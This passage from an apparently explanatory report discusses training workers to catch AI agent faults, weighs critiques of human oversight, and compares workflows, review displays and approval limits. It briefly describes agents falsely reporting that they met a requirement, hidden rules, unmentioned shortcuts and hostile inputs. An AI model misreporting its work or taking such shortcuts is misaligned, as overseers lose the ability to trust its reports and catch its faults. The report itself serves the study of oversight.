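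The exercise therefore needs to score false alarms as well as misses. In this invented example, two offices have the same results in round one and then improve in different ways. As before, sensitivity (d′) measures how well people tell faulty work from sound work.

| | Faults missed (of 48) | Sound cases rejected (of 48) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both offices, round one | 28 | 6 | 0.94 |
| Office A, round two | 17 | 8 | 1.34 |
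| Office B, round two | 17 | 17 | 0.75 |

Both offices miss 11 fewer faults in round two. Office A has become better at recognising faults, while Office B is just rejecting more of everything, whether faulty or not.

The d′ figures are for whole offices because four faulty cases per round are too few to measure one person's sensitivity. Individuals should get their raw counts instead. Half the staff should do the two sets of cases in the opposite order, in case one set is easier. Self-ratings would be a poor substitute for scores, since programmers who missed a hidden fault rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

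An annual session may not be enough, because alertness may fade very quickly. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. An employer could follow the session with three new cases a month, occasionally placing one unannounced in a practice copy of the normal work queue.

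Nobody has tested this exact session on office staff. An employer who tries it should keep a comparison group that gets the training later.

### Whether workers should carry this responsibility

Workers are often the first to see an AI agent fail, and they know what a finished job looks like. Employers already hold them responsible for work they approve, and European law will require trained overseers for high-risk AI systems. It seems unfair to hold workers responsible for an agent's mistakes without teaching them to find those mistakes.

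The opposing case begins with evidence that people are bad at overseeing algorithms. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that rely on such oversight and argues that people can't reliably provide it. Police in London, for instance, judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override risk scores, typically in ways that make decisions worse.

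Green argues that organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its bad predictions. This can be harder for staff than making the prediction themselves. He accepts that training can reduce automation bias, but cites research showing that training doesn't eliminate it.

This argument is very strong for a judge assessing a defendant's risk of rearrest, because nobody can look up the answer. It is weaker for the repairs clerk, who can check whether a booking exists without having to outperform the agent. Green also uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, so his evidence is less relevant to someone who checks a sample of finished work each week.

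Checking also takes time, which may cancel the benefit of using an agent. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on fixing the fault. If an agent saves six minutes per task and a proper check takes five, the net saving is only one minute. Checking one task in ten adds only half a minute per task on average but leaves nine in ten faults unexamined, which may be acceptable for leaking taps but not for gas leaks.

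The objection about blame is harder to answer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame an accident on a human operator who had little control over the automated system. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and early news reports attributed the accident to human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began.

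Green describes a more recent case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he also said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Better training might have prevented that arrest, but it would not have made the system more accurate.

Training could even make it easier to blame workers, because an employer can argue that a clerk with a certificate in AI oversight should have noticed a fault. However, Elish gives no reason to keep operators ignorant. The operators at Three Mile Island needed a water gauge and needed to know how to read it. A fair rule would let an employer hold someone responsible for missing a fault only if that person had access to the right record, enough time to check it and the power to stop the system.

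Training also can't teach workers to find the most serious failures, such as the hidden rules and unmentioned shortcuts described earlier, so developers and specialist testers have to remain responsible for finding them.

Green would move the main responsibility to institutions. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify it in writing and produce evidence that any human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. He proposes this for governments, but a company could also require the written justification and the evidence. The repairs office's scores are the kind of evidence it would need. If staff miss 17 of 48 planted faults when they are looking for them, the company shouldn't tell customers that a human checks everything.

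In a later paper, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025), Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues partly disagree with leaving the problem to institutions. They accept that regulation matters but argue that it can't work without ways to measure over-reliance, including studies with planted errors. They also warn that teaching users may achieve less and less if the tools encourage over-reliance.

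On balance, workers should learn to catch the faults they can see in ordinary records. Employers shouldn't count this training as a safeguard until they have measured how many faults workers catch, and developers shouldn't use it as a reason to test less.

### Changing the tool or the workflow

An employer can also change the work so that it depends less on people's vigilance. A popular suggestion, which Green considers promising, is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care doctors, who diagnosed skin conditions from photographs.

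Final accuracy was about the same whether people saw the AI's answer first or judged the case themselves first. Among the public, the share who got cases right only when the AI did was 8.4 percentage points higher when they saw its answer first, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Among doctors who saw the AI's answer with a written explanation, the share rose by 19 points. The effect of order sounds firmer in Columbia DBMI's account of the published study than in these preprint figures.

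However, the experiment may understate the benefit, because people who saw the AI's answer first then had to reconsider each case with that answer hidden, which few workplaces would ask of them. The drawback of judging first is that the person has to do the work. That is reasonable for a diagnosis or a job application, but it makes no sense when an agent has spent an hour comparing suppliers.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, go further and keep the person and the AI apart. Each judges the case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. Suppose people are right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance of a correct final answer is then:

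(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.928

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right, and the others cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. The result, 92.8%, is better than either could manage alone.

No team in the study worked this way, but the researchers used existing data from ten sets of judgments to calculate that this method would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. It would need the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

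The independent method is a worse defence against faulty AI, though. When the AI wrongly disagreed with someone, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person in the independent method chose correctly only 47% of the time. The method still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, so accepting its good answers helped more than accepting its bad ones hurt. An employer who wants the most correct diagnoses should consider the method, but not one who is worried about a misaligned system.

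Better displays have produced mixed results. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), two of six people found one error when they saw an agent's work as a connected series of steps, and nobody found it in an ordinary chat. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a display that listed a task's requirements and marked which ones the agent had met. When people spotted a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the display and 271 without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%.

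More worryingly, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 without it. If the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. A designer could avoid this by basing the ticks on an outside record, such as the booking system, instead of the agent's account.

Software could make that comparison for every booking, and the repairs office should use it if it can. Its checks would not lapse through boredom, and it would have caught the missing plumber at once. But it finds only the kinds of mismatch it has been programmed to detect. Staff are still useful for finding new kinds of fault, which an engineer can then add to the automatic check.

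For actions that are hard to undo, the limits and approvals described earlier are safer than training or a better display. Approval requests can also be infrequent. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, only 1,148 of 355,942 actions looked like irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Requiring approval for only those actions would have interrupted programmers about once every 310 actions, which is probably rare enough for them to read each request properly.

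| Kind of work | What to try first | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bookings, refunds and other tasks with an independent record | Automatic comparison, plus trained staff who check a sample | Faults outside the sample may go unnoticed |
| Diagnoses, grading and shortlisting | A person's own judgment before the AI's | It takes time, and the evidence of benefit is weak |
| Payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo | Limits on the agent, with approval for exceptions | People may approve without reading if requests are frequent |
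| Long reports and analyses | Review by someone who could do the work | Expert time is expensive |
| Work exposed to hidden rules or hostile inputs | Specialist testing before and after launch | Testers can't anticipate every attack |
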